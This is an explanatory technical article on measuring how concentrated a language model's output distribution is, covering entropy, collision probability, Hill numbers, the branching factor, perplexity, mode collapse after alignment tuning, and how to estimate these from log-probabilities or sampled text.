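# Measuring how concentrated a language model's outputs are, and using the measurement to control them

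## What an output distribution is and what its concentration means

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Paris" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "clockmaker" may take two or three. The next-token probabilities, and the probabilities of whole answers that follow from them, make up the model's output distribution. Concentration, the opposite of spread, is the degree to which that probability falls on a few options.

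The prompt "The capital of France is" has one good continuation, while "Write the first line of a story" has too many to list. The probabilities below are invented, but they illustrate what a model might assign to the first token after each prompt.

| "The capital of France is" | Probability | "Write the first line of a story" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.97 | The | 0.30 |
| located | 0.01 | Once | 0.20 |
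| a | 0.01 | It | 0.15 |
| the | 0.01 | In | 0.10 |
| | | When | 0.10 |
| | | She, He, Nobody | 0.05 each |

Entropy is the average of minus the log of the drawn token's probability. It is about 0.17 nats for the capital prompt (left) and 1.88 for the story prompt (right). The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 1.2 for the capital and 6.5 for the story. At this one step, the model's next word in the story is about as uncertain as a choice among six or seven equally likely words.

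### From one token to a whole answer

A model produces an answer by drawing one token, adding it to the text, computing fresh probabilities and drawing again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities met on the way. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

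Sampling follows one path down a tree in which each branch is a possible next word. Suppose the model draws "The" with probability 0.30, then "lighthouse" with probability 0.20, then "keeper" with probability 0.90. The opening "The lighthouse keeper" has probability 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90, or 0.054. The third step involved little choice because "keeper" was very likely once "lighthouse" had been drawn.

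Trees for ordinary text are uneven in this way. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives examples. After "Here is a short story: In", the next word could introduce a time, a place or a character. After "followed by" in a sentence where Abe leads the way through the forest, the next word is almost certain to be "Bob", the only other person in the story. Concentration at the second point simply reflects correct grammar and consistency with the earlier text.

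If every token in a 200-token story had probability 0.95, which is very concentrated, the product rule means the whole story would still come up only about once in 28,500 draws. Two long outputs will almost never match word for word, so searching for exact duplicates is a poor way to measure concentration. For the same reason, measures for long outputs usually average over tokens. The branching factor, for example, is the exponential of the entropy per token.

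Temperature is one of two standard ways to change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. It rescales the model's scores before they become probabilities. A setting below 1 sharpens the next-token distribution, and a setting above 1 flattens it. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, it keeps only "Paris" on the left side of the table and removes only two of the three rarest words on the right.

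### Base models and aligned models

A base model has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. Given "Write the first line of a story", it may well carry on with a second exercise, as a school worksheet would. An aligned model is a base model after further training to follow instructions or satisfy preferences. (The word claims no more than that: an aligned model in this sense need not have good values.)

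The further training usually uses one or more of three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model prompts with good answers and raise the probability of those answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The scorer may be an automatic checker for mathematics or code, or a learned model of human preferences, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

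All three stages move probability towards some answers and away from others, so any of them could reduce variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, attributes lost creativity to objectives that overemphasise a narrow set of preferred responses. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to the preference data, because raters systematically favour familiar text.

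### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model keeps producing the same few outputs even though many others would be acceptable. The term comes from image generation, where generative adversarial networks often produced the same few pictures. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to language models after comparing OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which was tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers.

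The post originally attributed the behaviour to RLHF. Its author later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and said so at the top of the page. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that some RLHF models have higher entropy than their base models. The original post had explained a real behaviour incorrectly, which shows the risk of inferring a cause from a concentration measurement.

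The follow-up treats mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in entropy. By that definition, a model that learned to answer "Paris" more reliably when asked for the capital of France would have collapsed. *PRISM* (2026) comes closer to what most people mean, describing collapse as an output distribution that concentrates on a small set of familiar meanings, but this also covers the Paris example. The definition has to include the clause about other acceptable outputs. Identifying those outputs requires knowing what the task allows, which can't be calculated from the probabilities.

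Stories written by language models are clearly concentrated. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four current models five versions of a bare request for a story and sampled each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Half featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times more frequent in these stories than in a corpus of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in the output, which made some gap with published fiction inevitable, but hardly one this large.

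The training data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after base training contain any of the 11 words, so the model was not simply copying the bulk of its training data. The share of stories containing them rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data, which is suggestive but does not establish which stage caused the concentration.

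Concentration need not be a problem for someone who asks for only one story. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people wrote for the same online forum prompts. The model stories resembled one another more than the human stories did, but a single story from a frontier model was a decent approximation of one written by a person.

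A model whose outputs have collapsed can still produce other options, such as rare words and rhymes, but seldom does. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models and found the word "light" in more than 40% of each model's poems. Yet each model also rhymed at least 3,794 distinct words.

### Three kinds of variability

When people say that a model's answers "vary", they may mean any of three things, and a concentration measure quantifies only one of them.

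When the model, prompt and sampling settings are fixed, outputs vary between draws because each one is sampled from the output distribution. Over a thousand draws, the spread of the outputs reflects the spread of the probabilities. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" should give nearly the same answer every time.

Each wording of a prompt has its own output distribution. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) provides an extreme case, in which an experimental model learned countries' capitals only from statements of the form "The capital of X is". Across sixteen ways of asking, its success ranged from 0.000 for the bare list entry "Capital of X:" to 0.995 for "Indeed, the capital of X is". The effect will not be this large in deployed systems, because none of them learns from only one sentence pattern. But a model can still be highly concentrated on one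 answer under one wording and on a different answer under another, and this difference can't be detected from the entropy of either distribution.

Pooling across prompts can mislead in the other direction. A thousand different story prompts may yield stories that look varied even if each prompt, when repeated, would produce the same story each time. Hamilton and Mimno's 88.3% is pooled over draws, wordings and models. Their five wordings ("Write a story", "Tell me a story" and so on) are near-synonyms, so the figure mostly reflects repeated draws and is weak evidence of how varied the responses to a more detailed request would be.

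The distribution also changes when the supplier replaces the model, possibly without notice, even if the operator keeps the same prompt. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different authors' perspectives. A new model can also favour different outputs, not only more or fewer of them. In the poems Matthews and Hamilton studied, the word "plea" appears in between 26% and 53% of those by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on size, and in no more than 2% of those by any other model. Switching models might therefore replace one overused word with another and leave the overall concentration unchanged.

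### What an operator can learn from the number

A concentration number estimates how much another draw from a model is likely to differ from the last one. This helps the person running the model decide whether ten drafts are worth generating instead of one. The estimate matters outside fiction too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a mathematical proof help only when they explore distinct lines of reasoning.

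Entropy does not measure how good the favoured answer is. A model that put 0.97 on "Lyon" instead of "Paris" could have the same entropy.

If the spread is wrong for the task, the operator can change the sampling settings, the context or the model, or have the model retrained. Whether the remedy appears to work then depends on the measurement. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested several ways to stop 20 models from reusing the same character names. Without any intervention, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected from fourteen equally common names. When the prompt listed the overused names and forbade them, the models overused new ones. Counting only the forbidden names would have made this look like a success. The better method generated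 several sets of names with the model and chose among them using a running tally of names already used, which reduced the 7.3% average to 0.4%.

Claude Shannon defined entropy in his 1948 theory of communication, and in 1951 he published data on how predictable English text is. Perplexity, the exponential of entropy, later became the usual score for language models on human-written text. A low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. The branching factor is the same calculation applied to text that the model itself generates.

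Yang and Holtzman proposed the branching factor as a diagnostic for language models in 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. They use the quantity, which they do not present as new, as a common explanation for findings that other researchers had noticed separately. These include that aligned models give similar answers across samples and are little affected by changes in temperature or truncation. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, adds two methods of control. One switches between a base model and its aligned counterpart from token to token, and the other samples more freely at the start of an answer than towards the end.

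## Choosing a measure of concentration

Two next-token distributions can have the same most likely token and still differ greatly in the rest. In distribution A, one token has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each. In distribution B, one token also has 0.7, but 300 others have 0.001 each. Depending on the measure, B is much more spread out than A, slightly more, or not at all.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
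|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.94 | 2.32 |
| Exponential of entropy | exp(H) | 2.56 | 10.2 |
| Collision probability | C = Σ pᵢ² | 0.520 | 0.490 |
| Inverse collision probability | 1/C | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Top probability | max pᵢ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of the top k options (here k = 4) | sum of the k largest pᵢ | 1.000 | 0.703 |

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and Σ sums over all options. The natural logarithm, ln, gives entropy in nats, and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. The effective number is the same in either base. O'Connor (2013), in *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index*, describes it as the number of sides on a fair die with the same uncertainty.

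Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws give the same option. The 7.3% rate at which two fictional characters shared a name was a collision probability, and the figure of fourteen equally common names was its inverse. Ecologists call collision probability Simpson concentration. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls its inverse the effective vocabulary size, and *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) uses collision probability itself as a cut-off for discarding unlikely tokens.

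For a sequence of T tokens, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, average the top probability over the steps and call the result the e-score:

e-score = (1/T) × (max p at step 1 + … + max p at step T)

B is four times as spread out as A when measured by the exponential of entropy, but only 6% more spread out when measured by the inverse collision probability. A and B have the same top probability. B's rare tokens contribute 2.07 of its 2.32 nats of entropy but only 0.0003 of its collision probability, because each has a probability of 0.001, which is one millionth when squared.

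### One family of effective numbers

The exponential of entropy and the inverse collision probability look like unrelated inventions, but both are effective numbers, and both equal n when there are n equally likely options. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, placed them in a single family while looking for a way to count the species in an ecological community. The formula for what ecologists now call Hill numbers is:

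D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order, q, sets how much the rare options count. At order 0 every option with any probability counts as one, so D₀ is 4 for A and 301 for B. The formula breaks down at exactly q = 1, but its limit there is the exponential of entropy. Order 2 gives the inverse collision probability. As q grows without limit, only the most likely option matters and D approaches 1/max p, which is 1.43 for both distributions. The logarithm of a Hill number is a Rényi entropy, the form that Tan and colleagues use:

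H_q = (1/(1−q)) × ln Σ pᵢ^q

The effective number never rises as the order rises, and it stays constant only when all the options are equally likely. A large gap between order 1 and order 2, as in B, is therefore a sign of a long tail of rare options.

Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that order 1 deserves its central place because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. His argument carries over to language models, with the reservation that a token with probability 0.001 may be a slip no reader would accept, whereas a rare species is still a real one. Order 0 counts every token with nonzero probability, which makes it useless on a raw next-token distribution. The model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so the count always equals the vocabulary size.

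Jost also insists on converting an index to an effective number before making comparisons. Sixteen equally common species have an entropy of 4 bits, only a third more than the 3 bits for eight equally common species, yet most people would call the larger community twice as diverse. Effective numbers match this intuition because they double when every option splits into two equally likely halves.

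Converting to effective numbers matters most when comparing the spread within groups to the spread of the pool. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 entirely different ones in Indonesia. Each community contains half of the pooled species, and the ratio of effective numbers is also 0.50. The ratio of entropies is 0.85. With the Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the collision probability, the ratio is 0.99, which wrongly suggests that the communities are nearly identical. If the countries were prompts and the species were answers, an analyst using raw indices could conclude that the two prompts produce the same answers when they share none.

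### Matching the measure to the question

The collision probability is the chance that a second draw repeats the first, so an operator who wants to know that chance should use it. It is 52% for A and 49% for B. The two distributions differ much more over many draws. In 100 draws, A can produce only its four tokens, while B would produce about 30 different ones on average. The exponential of entropy reflects that difference, although B's value of 10.2 does not predict how many distinct tokens will appear. The inverse collision probability barely reflects the difference.

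The top probability is the chance that a random draw matches the token the model would choose at temperature 0. The top-k share is useful when an application shows a shortlist. For example, an interface that offers four suggestions covers all of the probability in A and 70.3% of it in B.

Another advantage of entropy is that its value for the whole output equals the sum of the next-token entropies, each averaged over the openings the model might have written. Collision probability does not add up this way, because two outputs match only if their openings match too. It therefore weights each opening by the square of its probability, so averaging over ordinary samples gives the wrong total.

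None of these measures shows how easily a change of context would overturn the prediction. Liu and colleagues calculated how far a model's internal state could shift before its next-token distribution changed by more than a set amount. Among 360 high-confidence predictions, this margin was almost uncorrelated with the effective vocabulary size (0.08) but correlated more strongly with the gap between the raw scores of the top two tokens (0.62).

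### The branching factor

Entropy adds up across tokens, so it can describe outputs of any length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) derives the branching factor (BF) by replacing the irregular tree of possible continuations with one that has the same number of branches at every step.

Suppose outputs are N tokens long and their total entropy is H. The exponential of H is then the effective number of whole outputs. A balanced tree with B branches at every point has B endpoints after one step, B² after two and B^N after N steps. Setting the two counts equal gives:

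B^N = exp(H), so B = exp(H/N)

If 20-token outputs have a total entropy of 13.86 nats, there are effectively about a million of them. A tree with two branches at each of 20 steps also has about a million endpoints, so the branching factor (BF) is 2.

Small differences in BF compound with each token, and a model with a BF close to 1 can still produce many different outputs. Over 200 tokens, a BF of 1.2 corresponds to roughly 7 quadrillion effective outputs, and a BF of 1.3 to about nine million times as many.

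A single average also doesn't show where in the output the choices occur, as Yang and colleagues illustrate with two trees, each two tokens deep. In the evenly branching tree, the first token is a or b with equal probability, and the second is c or d with equal probability. In the front-loaded tree, the first token is a, b, c or d with equal probability, and it fully determines the second. Each tree has four equally likely outputs, a total entropy of 2 ln 2 and therefore a BF of 2. But fixing the first token leaves only one possible output in the front-loaded tree and two in the evenly branching tree. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring BF by position when the shape of the tree matters.

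The e-score does separate these trees, but for a poor reason. It is 0.5 for the evenly branching tree and 0.625 for the front-loaded one, the average of 0.25 and 1. The front-loaded tree therefore appears more concentrated, although its whole outputs are just as varied. This happens because the e-score takes an ordinary average of probabilities, even though probabilities multiply along a sequence.

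BF depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing raw values between model families. They write that longer tokens tend to lower BF. But by the definition of BF, longer tokens raise it if the texts and their probabilities stay the same, because the same total entropy is divided by fewer tokens. For example, four equally likely words have a BF of 2 if each word takes two tokens and 4 if each takes one.

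To address this, they report the ratio between a base model and its aligned version, which share a tokenizer. The ratio still depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although they call it tokenizer-invariant. Suppose alignment narrows sixteen equally likely words to four. With two tokens per word, the BF falls from 4 to 2, a ratio of 2. With one token per word, it falls from 16 to 4, a ratio of 4. This doesn't affect comparisons within a family, but for comparisons between families, dividing the total entropy by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

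Truncating the distribution before measuring it also affects the reported figure. Yang and colleagues calculate entropy after nucleus truncation, usually at p = 0.9. For distribution B, this keeps the top token and 200 of the 300 rare ones, which lowers the exponential of entropy from 10.2 to 5.5 but the inverse collision probability only from 2.04 to 1.65. Anyone who reports an order-1 measure should therefore state the truncation setting.

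The other choice is how to combine results across prompts. Yang and colleagues compute a BF for each prompt and average the BFs over the dataset. Jost advises against averaging effective numbers directly, because the average within groups can exceed the effective number for the pooled groups. He recommends averaging the entropies and converting the result to an effective number. For two prompts with BFs of 1 and 9, the direct average is 5, while averaging the entropies gives 3. Both calculations are valid, but a few very open prompts can dominate the direct average.

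### Deciding what counts as an option

Every formula so far needs a list of options, and the researcher has to decide what goes on it. The same model can look concentrated or spread out depending on that decision.

| Level | What counts as one option |
|---|---|
| Next token | One token at one point in the text |
| Whole output | One exact sequence of tokens |
| Final answer | The answer taken from the output, whatever the working |
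| Meaning | A group of outputs that mean the same thing |
| Word frequencies | One word, counted across a pool of outputs |

A model that solves an arithmetic problem may write its working in billions of ways and reach the same number every time, so its effective number of whole outputs can be enormous while its effective number of final answers is 1. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are two outputs with one meaning, which is why semantic entropy groups outputs by meaning before computing entropy. Merging options cannot raise an effective number, so the effective number of meanings or final answers is at most that of whole outputs.

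Next-token concentration and word frequencies can also differ in a less obvious way. Gu and colleagues asked eight models to write lists of hundreds of numbers that followed a stated distribution. One target, the same as distribution A, gave one number a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. The other target was nearly flat, with 0.2 for the number 4 and 0.1 for each of the other eight numbers from 1 to 9. A model that drew every number independently from the target would have an e-score of 0.7 on the first task and 0.2 on the second.

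All eight models were more concentrated than that at each step. Four of them, including Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-v3, had e-scores generally above 0.9 even on the flat task. Yet the frequencies in their finished flat lists missed the target by only 0.024 per number on average, slightly less than the 0.031 for the four models with lower e-scores. This could happen if a model wrote 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and repeated the cycle. Each token would be almost certain, and the list would match the target exactly. If the model wrote the same cycle on every run, the word frequencies would look well spread even though every output was the same.

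Many studies don't use model probabilities and instead compare sampled texts with one another, for example by counting shared phrases. Yang and colleagues give two cases to show that this measures something different from BF. In the first, two near-synonyms have almost identical continuations, but the BF is 2 because the model splits its probability equally between them. In the second, two tokens lead to very different texts, but the BF is close to 1 because the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01.

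They conclude that the two kinds of measure rank the cases in opposite orders. This is true for a measure of how different the texts can get. It is true for the average difference between pairs only if the synonyms count as almost identical, because just 2% of pairs in the 0.99 case would differ at all. The near-synonym case is the more useful warning, because ordinary language has many interchangeable words. In their experiments, BF correlated only weakly with the variety of words in the samples.

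### Perplexity on reference text

Perplexity has almost the same formula as BF and is easy to confuse with it. For a reference text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here xₜ is the token that appears in the text, usually one a person wrote, and the average runs over those tokens instead of tokens sampled from the model. O'Connor describes the result as the exponential of the cross-entropy between the text and the model.

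In an example from university lecture slides by Lascarides, a model that looks only at the preceding word has a cross-entropy of about 6 bits per word on a seven-word sentence, while one that ignores context has about 11. Their perplexities are therefore about 64 and 2,048. The slides also describe perplexity as an average branching factor. Yang and colleagues use the same phrase for the model's own output, so a reader has to check which text the average covers.

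The two quantities can differ widely. The earlier model put a probability of 0.97 on "Lyon" as France's capital. If "Paris" and two other tokens have 0.01 each, the model is highly concentrated, with an effective number of options of 1.2, but it is also badly mistaken, so its perplexity on the correct answer, "Paris", is 100.

### When the measures rank models differently

Market researchers sometimes show people an ambiguous prompt and study the associations it brings up. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) tested whether language models could replace people in these studies. For the human data, 173 students at a US university gave words they associated with five American cities and completed sentences about a great or a terrible trip to each. France and Albinsson gave six models the same tasks at five temperatures and with five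 styles of prompt, and collected a similar number of responses for each combination.

They then pooled the words in each set of responses and calculated six measures. Three were entropy, the share of the ten commonest words, and Simpson concentration, which is the collision probability of two words drawn from the pool. The fourth was Yule's K, an older index of repetition, in which n_w is the number of times word w occurs and N is the total number of words:

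K = 10,000 × Σ (n_w² − n_w) / N²

The last two were the number of distinct words divided by N and the number of words that occur exactly once divided by N.

Raising the temperature increased variety on all six measures, as did every prompt that went beyond the basic wording, but how the models compared depended on the measure. France and Albinsson used regression to hold the city, task, temperature and prompt constant. ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 were more varied than Gemini 2.5 Flash on four measures. Their entropy was higher, by 0.13 and 0.27 bits respectively, and they were less concentrated by the top-ten share, Simpson concentration and Yule's K. Gemini was more varied on the other two measures, with more distinct words and more one-off words in proportion to the total.

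Length probably explains much of the conflict. Compared with Gemini's responses, ChatGPT 5.1's were about 27 words longer and Mistral's about 20 words longer. Longer texts repeat common words, so the ratio of distinct words to all words tends to fall even as the vocabulary grows. ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral both used larger vocabularies than Gemini, so the two ratios are the weaker evidence here. The count of four against two also means less than it seems, because Yule's K is 10,000 × (C − 1/N), which is the Simpson figure with a small correction for length.

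A related difficulty is that the human responses rank differently depending on the measure. France and Albinsson compared them with each model at a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting, this time dividing entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The students ranked first on this normalised entropy in both sentence tasks and second in word association, but they were average on Simpson concentration in all three tasks. France and Albinsson suggest, plausibly, that people draw on a broad vocabulary but share a few common associations with each city.

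The normalisation may also have helped the students. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of options turns it into a measure of evenness. The students wrote some of the shortest responses, and a small pool of words tends to look even because few of them have repeated. Normalising can also reverse a ranking. For example, distribution A has a normalised entropy of 0.68 and distribution B only 0.41, though B has more than twice the raw entropy.

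Gemini at temperature 1.8, with a prompt asking it to sample from the full range of possible responses, came closest to the students' diversity scores in word association. Its topics overlapped with theirs, but France and Albinsson found that much of its variety came from elaborate compound adjectives. They had removed punctuation before counting, which would have turned any hyphenated compound into a single new word. "Wallet-emptying" and "wallet-draining" would have counted as different words, although a market researcher would learn the same thing from both, that the city is expensive.

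## Estimating concentration from log-probabilities or from sampled text

Every measure of concentration assumes the probabilities are known. Anyone running an open-weight model can see the probability of every token at every step. Some commercial services return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and others return only text. An operator can estimate concentration in all three cases, but the methods and their errors differ.

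### When every probability is available

Even with full access, nobody can compute the entropy of long outputs exactly, because that would mean visiting every branch of the tree. The usual approach is to follow a sample of paths:

1. Draw M outputs for the same prompt.
2. At each step of each output, compute the entropy of the whole next-token distribution. The sum over the steps is that output's realised entropy.
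3. Divide each realised entropy by the number of tokens in the output.
4. Average the M results and take the exponential.

Suppose M is 2 and both outputs have three tokens. The step entropies are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 nats in the first output, and 1.2, 0.1 and 0.2 in the second. The realised entropies are 2.1 and 1.5, or 0.7 and 0.5 per token. The per-token values average 0.6, which gives a branching factor (BF) of 1.82.

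Yang and colleagues use 50 outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they sum the exact entropies as above. For long ones, they replace the realised entropy with minus the log-probability of the output itself, which needs only the probability of the token drawn at each step. They recommend switching to the second calculation at a length between 20 and 50 tokens.

Their reason is the computation needed to sum over the vocabulary and the memory needed to hold full distributions. This burden seems avoidable, since a model has to compute the full distribution anyway to sample from it, and a program can calculate the entropy at each step and keep only that number. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) say in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that a very similar exact sum adds no computational overhead. The substitute is more useful when the full distributions are no longer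 available or a service never returned them.

### Why the log-probability can stand in for the entropy

The surprise of a drawn token is minus the log of its probability. The entropy at a step is the average surprise, so the surprise of a single draw is usually above or below it. In distribution A (one token at 0.7 and three at 0.1), the entropy is 0.94 nats. Drawing the top token gives a surprise of 0.36, which is 0.58 too low, and drawing any other gives 2.30, which is 1.36 too high. These deviations average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

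The deviation averages zero at every step, whatever text came before. Deviations at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens depend heavily on one another. When the model draws a later token, the earlier deviation is already fixed and the later one still averages zero, so their product also averages zero.

When deviations are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If no step has a variance above C, the sum over N steps has a variance of at most NC, and the average per token has at most C/N. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often the average deviation can be larger than any chosen ε:

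P(|average deviation| ≥ ε) ≤ C / (Nε²)

The right-hand side goes to zero as the output gets longer. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved this convergence for language models in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. Older versions of the theorem assumed that the tokens were independent or that the statistics of the text stayed constant, neither of which is true of a language model. The new proof requires only a lower bound on nonzero token probabilities.

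The output length needed for the substitute to be accurate depends on the tail of rare tokens. If every step had distribution A, the typical error after 100 tokens would be 0.09 nats, or about 9% of the BF. With distribution B (one token at 0.7 and 300 at 0.001), it would be 0.30 nats, or about 35%. Averaging 50 such outputs reduces the error for B to 0.04 nats. So the substitute should work well soon after 20 tokens at Yang and colleagues' sample size, but it could be poor for a single output of that length.

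Mudireddy and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each token from the 100 most likely. The surprise per token stayed within two standard deviations of the realised entropy per token in the outputs they plotted, including very long ones that had become repetitive or ungrammatical.

The surprise did not match the entropy for text that Llama had not written. It was several standard deviations above the entropy for an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text written by ChatGPT o1 Pro. It was below the entropy for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, almost certainly because Llama had memorised them. An operator therefore can't take text from a closed model, score it with an open one and treat the result as the closed model's entropy.

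Also, the theorem relates the surprise of an output only to the realised entropy of that same output. If a prompt produces a stock refusal half the time and a poem the other half, one sample gives information about only the refusals or only the poems, however long it is. Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a single typical sequence can give an efficient and accurate estimate is therefore safe to rely on only when different outputs have similar entropies per token.

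### Whether small samples are biased low

Yang and colleagues warn against the naive Monte Carlo estimator, which averages the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens. They argue that it underestimates entropy when there are few samples because it misses rare outputs, and that readers should treat absolute BF values as lower bounds.

Mudireddy and colleagues show that, for outputs of a fixed length, the surprise per token and the realised entropy per token both equal the total entropy divided by the length when averaged over everything the model might write. This equality doesn't depend on the number of samples, so an average over four outputs is noisier than an average over 64 but not biased.

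The hybrid estimator would have the supposed bias too. For long outputs, it divides the output's negative log-probability by its length. An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this is the same calculation as the naive estimator.

Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with five worked examples in each prompt. They estimated the entropy of the responses from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples. The estimate rose with each increase in the number of samples, which still needs to be explained.

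Skewed data could easily produce that pattern. Suppose one output in 50 has a realised entropy of 100 nats and the rest have 10, so the true average is 11.8. A batch of four contains none of the rare outputs 92% of the time and gives an estimate of 10. The other 8% of the time, it gives 32.5 or more. The average across many batches is still 11.8, but a graph of a single batch as it grows from 4 to 64 outputs would probably start too low and climb. Drawing many separate batches of each size would show whether skew is the only cause, because the average estimate would then be the same at every size.

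Alternatively, the estimate may have come from how often each output appeared, not from its probability. That method is biased low because the sample misses the tail of the distribution, which matters a great deal when only text is available. Variable length could also contribute. Dividing a batch's total surprise by its total number of tokens gives a ratio with a small bias in either direction, which shrinks as the batch grows.

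Taking the exponential introduces a separate upward bias, because an overestimate of entropy raises the BF by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the entropy per token varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a BF estimated from four outputs will be about 3% too high on average, and one from 50 outputs about 0.3% too high. This bias is too small to worry about, but it is another reason not to read a BF as a lower bound.

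Noise is the more practical concern, and computing exact entropies usually reduces it. Amini and colleagues studied the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and has the same structure as entropy. The plain estimator uses the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. Theirs computes the exact average over the vocabulary at each step and uses sampling only to choose the next token. Both are unbiased, and their estimator was the most stable of those they compared on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews.

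They also state that the sum of the step entropies can never have higher variance than minus the log-probability. That is true of any one step but can fail for a whole output. Suppose a model's first token is a with probability 0.75 or b with probability 0.25, and that three equally likely tokens can follow a but only one can follow b. All four outputs have probability 0.25, so minus the log-probability is always 1.39 nats, which is the total entropy. The sum of the step entropies is 1.66 after a and 0.56 after b, so it also averages 1.39 but has higher variance. Real models don't spread probability this evenly over whole outputs, so the exact sum remains the better default.

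### Length, truncation and tokenizers

Outputs differ in length, so an average can weight either every output or every token equally. If one output has 10 tokens at 0.1 nats per token and another has 100 tokens at 1.0 nat per token, the average is 0.55 nats per token when outputs are weighted equally and about 0.92 when tokens are.

| Method | Calculation | Nats per token | BF |
|---|---|---|---|
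| Average the two rates | (0.1 + 1.0) / 2 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Pool all the tokens | (1 + 100) / 110 | 0.92 | 2.50 |

Yang and colleagues average the rates, as do Zhang, Li and Li (2026) in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, a study of whether labelling a prompt by subject makes a model's outputs more stable. Averaging is useful for describing a typical output.

Pooling preserves the link with total entropy. The two outputs have an average length of 55 tokens and an average realised entropy of 50.5 nats. Multiplying the pooled 0.92 by 55 recovers that total, whereas 0.55 × 55 gives only 30. Pooling is therefore the better method for estimating the effective number of whole outputs. The two methods agree when entropy per token is unrelated to length, so a large gap between them may mean that a prompt produces two kinds of output, such as short refusals and long answers.

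Truncation causes a larger error than most of these. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 roughly halves the exponential of entropy for distribution B but lowers it only from 2.56 to 1.98 for A, so B appears 2.8 times as spread out as A instead of four times. Truncation will therefore shrink the measured difference between a model with a long tail and one without, even when the comparison is a ratio.

Whether to truncate depends on the purpose. If users receive text sampled at p = 0.9, the figure computed from the truncated distribution describes what they will see. Comparing the models themselves calls for the full distributions, or at least the same truncation setting for each model.

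The recorded probabilities must also match the sampling settings. Suppose a program samples from A at p = 0.9 but records the probabilities from before truncation. The average surprise then gives an effective number of 2.20, which is neither the truncated value of 1.98 nor the full value of 2.56. The error is worse at temperature 0, where the result is 1.43 for both A and B, however many rare tokens there are.

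Tokenizer differences affect all of these methods, so comparisons between model families still require the ratio of the base model's measurement to the aligned version's.

### When a service returns only the top few log-probabilities

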